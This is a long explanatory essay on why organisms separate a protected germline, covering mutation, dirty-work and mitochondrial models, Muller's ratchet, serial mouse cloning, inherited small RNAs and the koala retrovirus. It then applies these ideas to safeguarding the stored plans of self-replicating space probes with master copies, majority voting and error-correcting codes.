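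Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated populations of 500 organisms that formed gametes after ten cell divisions. Into 5 per cent of each population, they introduced a gene that set germ cells aside after three divisions. A gene with no effect would take over in 5 per cent of runs, so they counted early sequestration as advantageous if its gene took over more often than that. It was advantageous when copying errors were common and background damage was low. When background damage dominated, early sequestration avoided few mutations and lost the variation that helps selection remove them.

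In these simulations, early germline sequestration was less likely to spread in more complex bodies. The worst tissue determines an adult's fitness in the model, so an uneven distribution of mutants does more harm in a body with eight tissues than in a body with one. This strengthened selection for varied gametes, which worked against early sequestration. Large eggs also made early sequestration less likely to spread. They contain extra mitochondria, which the embryo can share out for several divisions without copying, and this keeps both its tissues and its early germ cells alike.

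Female animals nevertheless combine large eggs with an early germline. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that extra divisions within the germline restore the lost variation, and in their model these divisions help early sequestration spread. They could also explain why a human fetus makes more than 6 million egg precursors, of which only about 500,000 survive to puberty. The surplus would be a by-product of the divisions, and the precursors could die at random. *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline* favours a different mechanism, in which developing egg cells selectively gather good mitochondria. In its models, this mechanism fits the observed frequency of mitochondrial disease over a wider range of mutation rates than selection between individuals does.

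The 2016 model correctly predicts a broad difference between animal groups. Mitochondrial DNA changes 10 to 50 times as fast as nuclear DNA in mammals, but at least ten times as slowly in plants, corals and sponges. Tube anemones, which are relatives of corals, are an exception because their mitochondrial DNA evolves quickly and their larvae already have gonads. The model's numbers are not realistic, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can show which conditions favour early sequestration but not whether a given species meets them.

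### Dirty work

Some of a cell's most useful work damages its DNA. Mitochondria, for example, produce reactive chemicals as they release energy. The dirty work hypothesis, which Goldsby and colleagues attribute to Michod and Arnold Bendich, holds that bodies evolved separate germ cells so that other cells could do this work without harming the next generation.

Goldsby and colleagues tested the idea with self-copying computer programs. Each program was a "cell", and up to 25 cells formed a body. The world had room for 400 bodies, and each new body replaced an existing one. Cells earned resources by carrying out nine logical operations, such as NOT and XOR. NOT was harmless, but performing any of the others could randomly change instructions in the cell's code. When a body had collected enough resources, the software randomly picked one of the body's eligible cells to found a new body.

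At first, all cells were eligible to found a new body, and they performed only the logic operation NOT. Mutations during reproduction could introduce an instruction that made a cell and all its descendants ineligible. The researchers ran 30 populations at each of several levels of damage.

| Chance of changing each instruction, per harmful operation | What evolved |
|---|---|
| 0 | Few ineligible cells |
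| 0.000075 | Ineligible cells did 89% of the harmful work |
| 0.00075 | 72% of cells were ineligible and did 99% of the harmful work |
| 0.0075 and above | Ineligible cells became less common again |

At the damage level that produced the most ineligible cells, an ineligible cell performed about 64 harmful operations on average, compared with 0.6 for an eligible cell. This work gave each instruction in an ineligible cell about a 5 per cent chance of changing, compared with about 0.04 per cent in an eligible cell. Separating the two kinds of cell had little benefit when damage was rare, and the separation never began to evolve when damage was severe, because any harmful work ruined the cell that did it.

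The researchers had not expected the order of those first steps. Some cells began doing most of the harmful work while still eligible, which left others nearly undamaged. The cells doing that work became ineligible only later. To test whether this intermediate stage mattered, the researchers spread the damage evenly over all eligible cells, so that none could stay intact by doing less work. Only about 6 per cent of cells then became ineligible.

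They also tested whether selfish cells would destroy the arrangement. In some cells of each evolved body, they disabled the instruction that blocked reproduction. These defectors spread at first because they could now found new bodies, but they eventually died out because their offspring inherited more damage. In another experiment, the operations ranged from mildly to severely harmful. Of the 27 populations that evolved sterile cells, 24 performed the most harmful operation, compared with three of the 30 populations in which cells could not become sterile.

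The experiment shows that damage from useful work is enough to produce a germline, but its design may have made one step easier than it is in nature. A single instruction permanently excluded a cell and all its descendants from reproduction, so the programs did not have to evolve that barrier piece by piece. The experiment also provides little evidence about when a germline must separate. It could separate late and still be intact, as long as the cells it came from had avoided the harmful work.

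### Comparing the explanations

The mitochondrial model has difficulty explaining plants. It attributes their late germline to the variation that many cell divisions create, but microscopy suggests that the cells leading to a flower divide few times. The divisions inside the flower, which those counts leave out, may produce enough variation. Lanfear also points out that plant mitochondria often rearrange their DNA, although they have few single-base mutations, and that chloroplast DNA mutates faster than plant mitochondrial DNA. Counting either source of harmful mutations might make the model predict an early germline in plants instead of a late one.

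A low number of cell divisions fits the mutation explanation better, since a slowly dividing line of cells could give a tree most of the benefits of an early germline. But that makes it harder to explain why animals separate their germline so early. Body size and lifespan do not determine the timing. The roundworm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, separates its germline after four divisions, while trees that live for centuries do not seem to do so in the embryo.

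Radzvilavicius and colleagues also object that the male germline hardly looks protected. The testes are metabolically active and their stem cells keep dividing, so the researchers compare them to bone marrow, which also mass-produces one kind of cell. This does not matter in their model, because offspring do not normally inherit mitochondria from sperm. But blood, which comes from bone marrow, gains mutations much faster than sperm do, so male germ cells evidently have some protection for their nuclear DNA.

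None of the four explanations accounts for all these cases, and more than one may apply. Limiting mutation and avoiding dirty work explain most directly why germ cells should be protected. A lineage's way of growing probably also affects whether it can separate them early, because a plant or coral that keeps adding new reproductive parts needs cells that can still produce both body and gametes. The evidence for conflict as the original cause is weaker, since a single-celled stage removes much of the advantage selfish cells would have.

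### Muller's ratchet

Whatever its origin, a germline that mutates less helps a population keep its best genomes. In an asexual population, each offspring inherits all its parent's mutations and may add new ones. By chance, the individuals with the fewest mutations may all die without offspring or have only offspring with new mutations. The lowest number of mutations in the population then rises, and it almost never falls again because exact reversals are very rare. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

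The risk depends on how many individuals belong to the least-mutated class. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and s the fraction by which each one reduces reproduction. If the average individual carries L mutations, selection lowers that average by sL in each generation and mutation raises it by U. The two balance when L = U/s. If mutations arise independently and each reduces fitness by the same proportion, their number per individual follows a Poisson distribution, in which a fraction e^(−L) of individuals have none. In a population of N individuals, the class without mutations therefore has

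n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

members. With N = 1,000,000, U = 1 and s = 0.1, the average individual carries ten harmful mutations and n₀ is about 45. A million individuals thus depend on 45 to keep the original genome, and a few unlucky generations could eliminate them.

Halving the mutation rate to U = 0.5 raises n₀ to about 6,700 and makes an accidental loss far less likely. Milder mutations make the problem worse, because selection removes them more slowly. If U stays at 1 but s falls to 0.05, n₀ drops to 0.002, so the class without mutations cannot last. Sexual populations can recover from the loss, because two parents with different mutations can have a child with fewer than either.

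A population could also recover a lost mutation-free class by copying a stored original. Suppose the class has disappeared, but 1,000 of the million individuals in each generation are direct copies of the original. Even if copying the original causes an average of one error per copy, about 368 of the 1,000 will have none. They reproduce faster than the mutated majority, so their descendants spread. As long as the original stays intact, the population can restore this class however often it is lost.

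This works only for errors that slow reproduction. If an error spoils a probe's camera but does not affect how quickly it builds successors, then s = 0 and nothing removes the error. With one such error per copy on average, fewer than one lineage in a million would be free of them after 14 generations. New copies of the original would have working cameras but no reproductive advantage, so they would not displace the faulty probes. If an error made probes reproduce faster, the probes carrying it would outnumber those restored from the original. If each probe gives its successor a copy of its own master, the masters form an asexual population and the ratchet applies to them.

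### Which explanations apply to designed machines

The mutation explanation applies most directly to probes, because stored plans also gain errors when copied or damaged. The dirty work hypothesis applies too, because a probe's working plans may sit near hot machinery or suffer from constant use, which is a good reason to keep the master elsewhere. Severe damage prevented Goldsby's programs from evolving a germline because they had to evolve it through small, useful steps. An engineer can separate the master from the start, so severe damage strengthens the case for doing so.

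The mitochondrial model is useful mainly because it distinguishes copying errors from background damage. Keeping a master design out of daily use limits copying errors but not background damage. In the model, organisms reduce their mutations by producing varied offspring, the worst of which fail. Probes could rely on this only if they inherited differences, which a master design is supposed to prevent. Engineers can instead repair the stored design directly, for example with error-correcting codes.

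Conflict between cells matters least for an ordinary probe, because its engine and camera cannot reproduce by themselves. It would matter if the probe consisted of many small self-copying units, any of which could supply the plans for the next probe, because the fastest copiers would have an advantage. Designers could prevent this by denying the units access to the master. If each new probe started from a single set of plans, a selfish unit could still supply them, but its copies would have no cooperative units to exploit in the next probe.

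Natural selection might not preserve any of these arrangements. The defectors in Goldsby's experiment died out because their damaged code soon harmed their descendants. Suppose a fault caused a probe to copy its working plans instead of the master. If those plans were badly damaged, its descendants would soon fail too. But if damage was rare and skipping the master saved time, its descendants would reproduce faster than probes that still copied the master.

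## Experiments and natural cases that test the barrier

In 1887 Weismann began cutting the tails off white mice to see whether their young would have shorter ones. Many people then believed that offspring could inherit a parent's injuries. At a scientific meeting that year, an exhibitor had shown tailless kittens whose mother had reportedly lost her tail under a cartwheel. Weismann bred the mutilated mice and removed their young's tails too. By 1888, five generations of mutilated parents had produced 901 young, all born with normal tails.

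The result was evidence against stories like the one about the kittens, but the experiment tested little else. Most believers in the inheritance of acquired characters were thinking of use, disuse and climate, which change a body by making it respond, whereas a tail cut off with a knife is not lost through such a response. Farmers had also docked sheep for generations and still got lambs with long tails. Even Darwin's pangenesis was compatible with the result, because a mouse might have shed gemmules from its tail before losing it. Weismann was answering people who offered mutilations as evidence, and he did not claim to have settled the wider question.

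### Ovaries in a foreign body

A better test is to let eggs grow in a female that differs from the donor in some inherited trait. Walter Heape nearly did this in the 1890s, when he moved fertilised rabbit eggs into a female of another breed and the young still resembled their genetic mother, but those eggs had finished growing before he moved them. Castle and Phillips announced a test with immature eggs in *A successful ovarian transplantation in the guinea-pig* (1909) and gave their full account in *On Germinal Transplantation in Vertebrates* (1911).

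They removed the ovaries of a young albino guinea pig and replaced them with ovaries from two young black ones. Albino parents always have albino young, so if this female mated with an albino male, any dark offspring had to come from the grafts. She gave birth to two young 198 days after the first operation and to a third that October. She later died of pneumonia with three more in her womb. All six were black with a few red hairs, and one had a white foot.

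The red hairs and the white foot might have come from the albino body's influence. To check, Castle and Phillips mated the same male with an ordinary black female, and her five young were also black with red hairs. White patches were common in the male's family, so the white foot probably came from him too. One of the black daughters, mated with her father, had two albino young and one black, about what a daughter of a black mother should produce.

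Guthrie had reached the opposite conclusion from experiments on chickens. He exchanged the ovaries of black and white hens, then mated one white hen carrying a black hen's ovary with a black cock. Her twelve chicks were white with spots, which Guthrie attributed to the foster mother's influence on the eggs. Castle and Phillips thought it more likely that the hen's own ovary had grown back. Guthrie had placed the grafts exactly where the old ovaries had been, so he could not distinguish regrown tissue from grafted tissue. In Castle and Phillips's own series of about 75 guinea pigs, ten regrew ovarian tissue, while only one had produced young from a graft by the time the account went to press. A second did so just afterwards.

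The black guinea pigs show that nearly a year inside an albino did not change the eggs' genes for black fur into genes for white. Because the experiment produced only six young and tracked only fur colour, it could not have detected a small effect or an effect on other traits.

### Fifty-eight generations of cloned mice

Cloning by nuclear transfer bypasses the germline's protection of DNA. Researchers put the nucleus of a body (somatic) cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, so the new animal inherits its nuclear DNA directly from a somatic cell. If they then clone the clone, each generation is copied from the somatic DNA of the one before.

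Teruhiko Wakayama and his colleagues in Japan began serially cloning mice in 2005, starting with one female. They used cumulus cells, the body cells that surround an egg in the ovary. When a clone was three months old, they took cumulus cells from her to make the next generation. Earlier attempts with mice had failed after about six generations, but the team treated these embryos with trichostatin A, a drug that helps the egg reset the donor nucleus. *Limitations of serial cloning in mammals*, published by Wakayama, Ito and colleagues in March 2026, reports the complete results. The series took 20 years and more than 30,000 attempts, and produced 1,206 clones, according to TimesLIVE's *Mouse study shows repeated cloning causes grave genetic mutations* (2026).

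The success rate is the number of mice born per 100 cloned embryos transferred to surrogate mothers. The figures come from Tomma's *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone* (2026) and Nature Asia's *Limitations of repeated cloning in mice* (2026).

| Generation | Births per 100 embryos | Condition of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Healthy |
| 26 | 15.5 | Healthy, at its highest success rate |
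| 27 to 56 | Falling, rapidly after generation 40 | Healthy, with growing genetic damage |
| 57 | 0.6 | Normal lifespan |
| 58 | 0.6 | All the pups died soon after birth |

The last pups had no visible abnormalities. Wakayama told the news agency AFP that the cause of their deaths is unknown (The Straits Times, *Mammals cannot be cloned infinitely, mice study discovers*).

The team sequenced ten clones from different generations. The Natural Historian's *When Genomes Fail*, a biologist's commentary on the paper, gives an average of about 70 new single-base changes and 1.5 structural changes per generation. Compared with the founder, a 57th-generation mouse had about 3,700 single-base changes, 80 small insertions or deletions, and at least 80 structural changes, 16 of which affected 40,000 bases or more. It had lost one of its two X chromosomes, and its chromosomes 7 and 9 had exchanged pieces.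 Such large changes are rare in the germline of mice that reproduce sexually.

These mice stayed healthy for so long partly because they had two copies of nearly every gene, and a working copy can often compensate for a broken one. The researchers removed this protection by making unfertilised eggs develop into embryos with two identical sets of chromosomes. With eggs from ordinary mice, 91 per cent of such embryos reached the blastocyst stage, a hollow ball of cells ready to implant. With eggs from the 25th generation, only 12.7 per cent did, and with eggs from the 53rd, none. Much of the harm was therefore already present by the 25th generation, when the success rate was near its peak.

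After 25 rounds of cloning, RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute where the work began, announced 581 clones. The team had not sequenced any genomes, and wrongly concluded that re-cloning could probably continue indefinitely. Anyone who tests a copied design only by checking that the product works could make the same mistake, especially if the design has spare parts that hide its faults.

### Why the clones mutated faster

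The same laboratory also bred mice by mating brothers with sisters for more than 60 generations over the same two decades. These mice gained about 22 single-base changes per generation, less than a third of the clones' rate, and their fertility did not decline. Both groups had about three generations a year, so the clones did not have more time to mutate per generation.

One possible explanation is that the clones' DNA came from body cells, which generally mutate faster than germ cells. Another is that nuclear transfer damages DNA. Le Page (2026), in *Cloning has an unexpected problem*, reports both possibilities, but the experiment was not designed to separate them. Nuclear transfer could account for at most about 70 single-base changes per generation in the surviving clones, since that was the total from all causes.

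Seventy changes is surprisingly few for DNA from a body cell. Milholland and colleagues' rate for mouse skin, 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ changes per base, would give about 2,400 changes in a cell with 5.4 billion bases. Cumulus cells may mutate much less than skin, or the skin figure, which came from five cells of one mouse, may be too high. The cloning result covers only one kind of body cell and one procedure, so the threefold difference is a poor estimate of how much the germline reduces mutation in general.

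It is also unclear why the decline began when it did. Single-base changes appeared at a fairly steady rate, but large structural changes became common only after the 25th generation, and the proportion of mutations likely to alter a protein nearly doubled. Montoliu, in *Reacción a "Serial mice cloning cannot be sustained indefinitely"*, suggests that the line could correct or eliminate chromosome faults until about then. Embryos with the worst faults probably died throughout, which would have removed some damage early on. Later, every available donor carried a heavy load of mutations, as expected from Muller's ratchet in such a small asexual population.

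### What mating restored

The researchers mated clones with ordinary males to see whether sexual reproduction could rescue the line. Clones from the 20th generation had normal litters of about ten pups, but those from the 50th and 55th had only two or three. When the pups of the 55th-generation clones grew up and bred, they had litters of about seven. The placentas of these grandchildren were nearly normal, whereas those of the clones were abnormally large in every generation.

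The recovery does not require any DNA repair, although Nature Asia's summary suggests that natural mating repairs the mutations. Each cross with an ordinary mouse replaced half of the remaining clone DNA with DNA from a line that had never been through the cloning chain. A clone of the 55th generation had roughly 3,600 single-base changes, most of them on only one of two matching chromosomes. Each of its pups would inherit about 1,800 of these changes and get an undamaged set of chromosomes from its father. If that pup also mated with an ordinary mouse, its young would inherit about 900. Embryos that received a fatal combination of mutations died, which explains some of the small litters and left survivors with less damage.

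### Copying from frozen cells instead

Suppose the team had frozen cumulus cells from the founder and used one for every later clone. Each clone would have gained its own 70 or so mutations, but none of them would have passed to the next. With μ new mutations per act of cloning, the expected number in generation n is

serial copying: M = μn

copying from the founder: M = μ

For μ = 70 and n = 57, serial copying predicts 3,990 mutations, close to the 3,700 observed, and copying from the founder predicts 70. If every clone had been copied from the founder, the birth rate would presumably have stayed near the initial 7 per cent instead of falling to 0.6 per cent. It might not have risen to 15.5 per cent either, if that improvement came from selecting nuclei that happened to clone well, because later clones would not have inherited it.

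Frozen cells can last for decades. Tomma describes the cloning of black-footed ferrets from the cells of an animal that had died about 30 years earlier. Supply is a bigger difficulty, because more than 30,000 attempts need more than 30,000 nuclei. If the frozen stock were too small, the researchers would have to grow more cells in a dish, and each division would copy the DNA again. Cheng, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Epigenetic Drift and the Generational Limit of Serial Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, note that long periods in culture increase the proportion of cells with chromosome faults. Pig researchers sometimes clone a clone for this reason, since a new fetus supplies fresh cells, but doing so adds another generation of cloning.

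Repeated cloning may also fail in pigs for a different reason. In one series that Cheng and colleagues cite, the number of piglets per surrogate fell from 0.45 in the first generation to 0.11 in the second and 0.06 in the third. They attribute such declines mainly to epigenetic drift, a buildup of faulty chemical marks that the egg fails to reset. Methylation near the growth-related gene *H19* decreased step by step over three generations of cloned pigs. But another series, using cells from salivary glands, showed no clear decline, and the 58 generations of mice showed no comparable buildup of faulty marks.

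Every mouse in Wakayama's series also began in a fresh egg from an ordinary mouse. The egg supplied the proteins that read the transferred DNA and built the embryo, so faults in this machinery could not pass from clone to clone. The experiment therefore measured drift only in the plans (the DNA), because each generation received a new constructor (the egg's machinery) from outside the cloned line.

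### Small RNAs from the neurons of worms

The body can influence a germ cell by changing its DNA sequence or by changing only how later generations use that DNA. A changed sequence lasts because cells copy it with the rest of the DNA, whereas a chemical mark or a small RNA lasts only if something renews it in each generation. If renewal succeeds in 70 per cent of cases, for example, 17 per cent of lines of descent still have the mark after five generations and 3 per cent after ten.

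The roundworm *C. elegans* provides the best evidence for influences of the second kind. In 2019 Oded Rechavi's laboratory in Tel Aviv took worms that lacked RDE-4, a protein that helps make many small RNAs, and restored it only in their neurons. This altered the small RNAs in the germ cells and reduced the activity of some germline genes. It also improved the worms' ability to move towards an attractive smell under stress. This improvement lasted for at least three generations, even in descendants with no working RDE-4.

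The neurons' RNAs seem to enter germ cells through a transport protein called SID-1. Inside, the RNAs act through HRDE-1, a protein that uses small RNAs to find matching genes and silence them. *The Heritability of Behaviors Associated With the Host Gut Microbiota* notes that nobody yet knows how the neurons release these RNAs into the body.

A worm has a few hundred offspring, so a fixed supply of RNA would thin out several hundredfold in every generation. *Stress resets ancestral heritable small RNA responses* explains that worms prevent this with enzymes that make new small RNAs, using the target gene's RNA as a template. It also reports that stress can wipe out an inherited response. *Small RNAs Worm Up Transgenerational Epigenetics Research* (Grishok, 2021) describes mechanisms that limit how long such inheritance lasts. Worms can evidently both maintain these RNAs and end their effects,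 and neither process changes the sequence of the genes concerned.

### Inherited avoidance and a failed replication

Other experiments test whether worms pass on what they learn during their lives. Worms are at first attracted to the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but it makes them ill, and within hours they learn to avoid it. Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton reported that their descendants also avoid it for four generations without having been exposed to it. According to *Caenorhabditis Elegans as a Model for Environmental Epigenetics*, a single small RNA from the bacterium, P11, is enough to start the effect. *A natural bacterial pathogen of C. elegans uses a small RNA* reports the same pattern with *Pseudomonas vranovensis*, a species that worms encounter in the wild. Avoidance lasted through the fourth generation of descendants and disappeared in the fifth.

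*Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust* describes another laboratory's attempt to repeat the work with *P. aeruginosa*. As Murphy's group had reported, the trained worms and their offspring avoided the bacterium, and a gene that responds to it became more active in a pair of sensory neurons. But after many attempts and changes of protocol, the researchers could not reliably find either effect in the grandchildren. They did not identify why their results differed from those of Murphy's group.

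The disagreement matters for inheritance because a worm's eggs are inside it during training, so its offspring could be responding to direct exposure. Avoidance in the grandchildren is much better evidence that something passed through the germline. Murphy's group has continued to study the effect, and *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues, 2025) examines which genes it needs. Andrés Vidal-Gadea's laboratory, which took no part in the earlier work, also reported avoidance in the grandchildren in 2025. The effect may be real but depend on details of how researchers grow the bacteria and test the worms. The case for RNA passing from body to germline does not depend on this effect, because the work on RDE-4 used a different method.

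### The dispute over mammals

Some claims about mammals are more striking. In 2005 Michael Skinner's laboratory injected pregnant rats with vinclozolin, a fungicide that interferes with sex hormones, and reported that nearly all their male descendants over four generations had fewer or weaker sperm. In 2014 Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler gave male mice mild electric shocks whenever they smelled acetophenone, which smells like cherries. Their offspring and grandchildren startled more strongly at that odour than at others. The trained males' sperm also had less methylation on the gene for a receptor that detects acetophenone.

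One objection is that many reports of inherited effects stop before the first generation that was not directly exposed. A chemical given to a pregnant rat also reaches her fetuses and the germ cells inside them, so both her children and grandchildren are directly exposed. Her great-grandchildren are the first generation to escape exposure. If only a father is exposed, his grandchildren are the first. Effects reported in earlier generations could reflect ordinary poisoning or poor nutrition in the womb.

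Parents can also influence their young without using the germline. A stressed father may change how his mate treats her pups, and families share food and microbes. Experimenters can largely exclude these routes with in vitro fertilisation and foster mothers. Dias and Ressler used in vitro fertilisation for part of their work, and the offspring still had enlarged brain structures for receiving signals from the receptor. Researchers cannot use such controls in studies of people. The best-known of these studies link food supplies in the Swedish parish of Överkalix to the death rates of grandchildren, but families there also passed on land, habits and genes.

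A mark from a parent's body would also have to survive two rounds of methylation erasure, one in the germ cells and one in the early embryo, or leave something that could rebuild it. Piroska Szabó's laboratory tested this in 2015 by exposing pregnant mice to vinclozolin and two other chemicals that disrupt hormones. It found changes in the germ cells of the exposed fetuses, but these did not persist into the next generation's germ cells.

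There are also reasons to doubt the original results. Other groups gave vinclozolin to pregnant rats and did not find the lasting infertility. The psychologist Gregory Francis calculated that Dias and Ressler's experiments had succeeded more consistently than expected for groups of that size, even if the effect was real. He suspected that unsuccessful tests or analyses had gone unreported.

A 2023 experiment from Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte's laboratory makes it harder to dismiss such inheritance altogether. The researchers added methylation to the control regions of two genes in mouse stem cells and used those cells to make mice. The marks passed through several generations, along with changes in metabolism. The marks disappeared in each parent's early germ cells and returned in its offspring after implantation, so some other signal must have preserved the information. The result is good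 evidence that a mammal can transmit an altered mark, but because the researchers added the marks themselves, it leaves open whether anything that happens to a body can create one in its germ cells.

### A virus in the koala germline

Retroviruses can make lasting changes to inherited DNA. They store their genes as RNA, copy them into DNA inside an infected cell and insert that DNA into the cell's chromosomes. They usually infect body cells, but if they infect a germ cell, offspring can inherit the virus's genes.

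A retrovirus is now entering the koala germline. In 2006 Rachael Tarlinton, Joanne Meers and Paul Young reported that the koala retrovirus, which also spreads as an infection, had become part of the animals' inherited DNA, and they found it in sperm. Parents and their young had viral DNA at some of the same places in their chromosomes, while unrelated koalas had it at different places. An insertion that had entered the species long ago would normally be at the same place in every koala.

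The virus has also not reached every population. All the koalas tested in Queensland had it, but many on Kangaroo Island, off the southern coast, where people had introduced koalas in the 1920s, did not. Researchers later estimated that the virus entered the germline less than 50,000 years ago, which is very recent for an inherited retrovirus.

The virus is an exception to the Weismann barrier even in the barrier's narrow, genetic sense, because it can carry information from somatic DNA into germline DNA. A body cell with viral genes in its DNA can release virus particles, and a particle can infect a germ cell and insert those genes into its chromosomes. This route works only for the virus and whatever sequences it happens to carry, so the body cannot use it to record its own experience. The transfer does not depend on any failure of copying or repair, and accurate copying and repair preserve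 the insertion once it is in place.

A parent with the insertion on one of two matching chromosomes passes it to half of its young on average. In a stable population, where each parent leaves two surviving young, about one of them will carry it, so the number of copies changes only through chance or selection. There is no fading like that seen in worms. A master design would have the same weakness if outside instructions could get into the stored file, because every probe built from it would receive them.

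Koalas with the virus often develop leukaemia and other cancers, and researchers have found viral insertions near cancer-related genes in their tumours. The koala germline has begun to respond to the virus, but its defence still seems to be at an early stage. In 2019 William Theurkauf's laboratory found piRNAs made from the virus's RNA in koala testes. Most had the same sequence as that RNA rather than the complementary sequence they would need to target it.

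Some insertions can also no longer produce a virus. Ulrike Löber and colleagues found in 2018 that many had recombined with an older virus-like sequence in the koala genome, which replaced genes they needed. Such damage can make an insertion harmless, but rarely removes all of its DNA. DNA from retroviruses that entered the germline of human ancestors, mostly millions of years ago, still makes up about 8 per cent of the human genome.

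## Designs that keep a probe's plans from changing

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that no other intelligent species exists in our galaxy, because such a species would have sent out self-replicating probes and we would have found them here. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. They reasoned, according to Wiley (2011) in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, that a mutation might one day lead a probe to destroy its makers, or free it from the limits on its reproduction, and its descendants could then turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, estimates that this scenario would produce about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, which would then consume one another. Sagan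 and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler had, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel.

Others had raised the same worry a year earlier, in replies to Tipler that *Physics Today* printed in March 1982. A summary of the replies in *Science Frontiers* includes the point that radiation in space might alter a probe's programs and therefore its objectives.

By Wiley's account, Tipler conceded in his 1980 paper that probes could mutate but thought that engineers, unlike evolution, could plan for it. They could build in restrictions that would keep any altered probe from ever working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and if the file changes, so does the number.

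Wiley's main evidence is ordinary computer memory. Each bit (a single 0 or 1) is stored as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to read and recharge it many times a second. Each recharge in effect makes a copy of the previous copy, yet uncorrected errors are very rare. Copying from copies can therefore be very accurate, provided that every round restores the bit to a clean 0 or 1 before it fades too far.

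Wiley also compares probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ replications, one for each star, while the cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime. If a probe were as likely as a cell to turn cancerous at each replication, the risk for the whole galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Wiley expects engineers to make the risk far lower still. But the comparison understates the probes' risk, because a body destroys many of its abnormal cells, often with help from other cells, and probes that are light years apart cannot do this for each other. Cancer also usually takes several mutations in one line of cells, and a line of probes would have hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate them.

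Some critics expect mutation to hold the probes back instead. Wiley discusses Chyba and Hand's argument that mutant probes would prey on the others and slow the expansion, but he doubts that predators could catch probes that always move outwards at full speed. Predators and runaway replicators would both need an inherited change, most obviously in the plans.

### Three ways to supply the plans

A new probe's plans could come from its parent's working plans, from a master design at home, or from a sealed master that the parent carries.

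The first arrangement is serial copying, in which each probe copies its own working plans for its successor. Freitas and Merkle note that von Neumann's machines, the lunar factories that NASA studied in 1980 and all living things carry a complete set of plans on board. Such a probe would need nothing from outside to copy its plans, so distance would not affect the copying, but its successor would inherit any damage to the plans.

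The second design is the broadcast architecture, in which the replicating machines store no plans. K. Eric Drexler described a version in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book about machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. A central computer would send out instructions, for example as pressure pulses in a fluid, and many simple constructors would carry them out. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends RNA copies of its genes to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins.

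They list three advantages. The part that has to replicate is smaller and simpler, because it needs no memory for plans and little machinery for interpreting them. The operator can switch all the constructors to a new product by changing the instructions. A constructor can do nothing without the signal, so they call the arrangement "inherently safe". The 1980 NASA study had considered a similar design, in which workers on Earth would directly control a lunar factory.

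Even the nearest star is more than four light years away. If a probe's robot arm dropped a bolt there, controllers at home would learn of it more than four years later, and their correction would take just as long to arrive. This delay makes step-by-step control unworkable. The makers could instead send the complete plans, which the probe would store, use to build its successors and then erase. Plans of 10¹² bits would take about 12 days to send at a million bits a second, or about 32 years at a thousand bits a second.

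If the makers transmit the design to the probes, they can keep a single master and look after it themselves, but they would have to go on transmitting for as long as the expansion lasted. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 500,000 years to go 50,000 light years, even if they never stopped to build anything. If the signal ended, every probe that depended on it would stop reproducing, which is safe but ends the mission. Relay stations could strengthen the signal, but each would add another copying step. A probe that receives its design by signal could also accept instructions from outside, much as the koala's germline took in a virus, so it would need some way to recognise a genuine signal.

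In the third arrangement, every probe carries a master in a memory that its other systems can read but not alter, so it does not depend on anyone at home. If it loses its master, it can finish its own mission but cannot build successors unless a neighbour sends a replacement master. The weakness, again, is that each master is copied from an earlier one.

The makers could avoid that chain by making all the masters at home and loading them into the first probe, which would divide them among its successors. This resembles the human ovary, whose stock of eggs forms before birth. But the stock would run out. If a master weighed one gram, enough masters for 10¹¹ probes would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Even a smaller stock would have to survive the whole journey undamaged.

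| | Serial copying | Plans sent from home | Sealed master in every probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the next master | Nobody, as there is none | The makers, who keep the only one | The parent probe |
| If the plans or signal are lost | That probe has no more successors | All dependent probes stop reproducing | That probe has no more successors without a replacement |
| If the plans are damaged | Successors inherit the damage | Later probes get fresh plans | Working copies can be replaced; damage to the master is inherited unless a check catches it |
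| Effect of distance | None on the copying | Delays of years to tens of thousands of years | None on the copying, but a replacement takes years |

Another way to keep control of the plans is to build every machine in one central factory. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a 2019 paper about self-replicating machines on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben judged this impractical because it would give up the rapid growth that makes self-replication attractive. They proposed instead to let the machines copy their own plans and to make the copying extremely accurate.

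### Voting, error-correcting codes and checksums

The simplest protection is to store several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Ellery and Eiben give one wrong bit in a million (10⁻⁶) as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications. If five copies each have that chance of being wrong at a given bit, and their errors are independent, the vote goes wrong only when at least three fail together:

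10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

A probe can store five copies of its plans and settle each bit by majority vote. The vote gives the wrong bit if at least three copies are wrong, and there are 10 ways to choose three copies out of five. Voting is easy to build, but five copies take up five times the memory. It also depends on the copies failing separately, and a burst of radiation could damage all five if they sit side by side.

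Error-correcting codes achieve more with less memory. They add extra bits, calculated from the data, so that valid messages differ from each other in many places. A small error then produces something that is not a valid message but is still closest to the right one. In the Hamming (7,4) code, for example, every four bits of data get three extra bits. Any two of the 16 valid seven-bit words differ in at least three positions. If one bit flips, the damaged word is one step from the original and at least two from any other valid word, so the decoder can restore it. In general, a code can correct e errors in a block if

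2e + 1 ≤ d

where d is the smallest number of positions in which two valid blocks differ.

Spacecraft often use a Reed–Solomon code, which works on groups of bits called symbols. The version that Ellery and Eiben discuss uses blocks of 255 eight-bit symbols, 223 of which are data. Its d is 33, so it can repair up to 16 wrong symbols per block, and it makes the file only 14 per cent larger. It is particularly good at repairing damage to neighbouring bits, because eight wrong bits in one symbol count as a single error.

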